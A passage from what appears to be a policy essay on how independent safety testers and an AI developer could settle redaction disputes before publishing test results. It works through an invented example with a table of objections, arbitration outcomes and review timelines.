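Members of the developer's security and research staff review the paper. Its communications staff see the paper on day 19, which gives them time to write a reply but not to negotiate the wording. If the developer releases the model before day 21, the team may publish its failure rates and its criticism of the risk report on the day of release.

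Suppose the developer in the invented example objects to everything it can think of.

| Part of the draft | The developer's objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate of 30% | Commercially sensitive | Stays, because safety results are never confidential |
| Separate rates of 2% and 58% | Reveal what was in the training data | The arbitrator keeps them |
| Prompts | Attackers could copy them | Cut until day 90 |
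| Architecture and training method | Competitors could copy them | Cut, with a review on day 365 |
| Resemblance between the training questions and the test | Reveals what was in the training data | The arbitrator keeps one sentence and cuts the details |
| Judgement that the risk report is wrong | Inaccurate | Stays, because inaccuracy is not a ground for cutting |

On day 11 the team also accepts the developer's correction that the tested model ran without the public filters, and adds this to the paper. The redaction statement lists three cuts, with the length of each and the reason for it, and includes a note that readers can't repeat the test until the prompts are published.

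Readers therefore learn on day 21 that the model fails 2% of questions like those it was trained on and 58% of new ones, and why the developer's figure was misleading. They do not learn how to make it fail or build it.

Suppose, as before, that the team finishes 45 days after the model's release and the developer releases a successor on day 90. A 21-day review leaves 24 days in which the tested model is still the developer's latest. The six weeks that the EU code allows would leave three days.

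An arbitrator could easily settle the two disputed passages in the example within a week. An assessment like METR's in November 2026, where Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, could produce dozens of harder disputes. The arbitrator would then need several colleagues, or the developer would need to send its objections in stages while the team was still working.

The developer could still damage the study before day 0 by withholding its training questions, though the team would report the refusal in the paper. The developer could also end the team's access as soon as the first bad results appeared. The registry would then show that the study had started and stopped, and the contract would let the team submit whatever it had found by that day.
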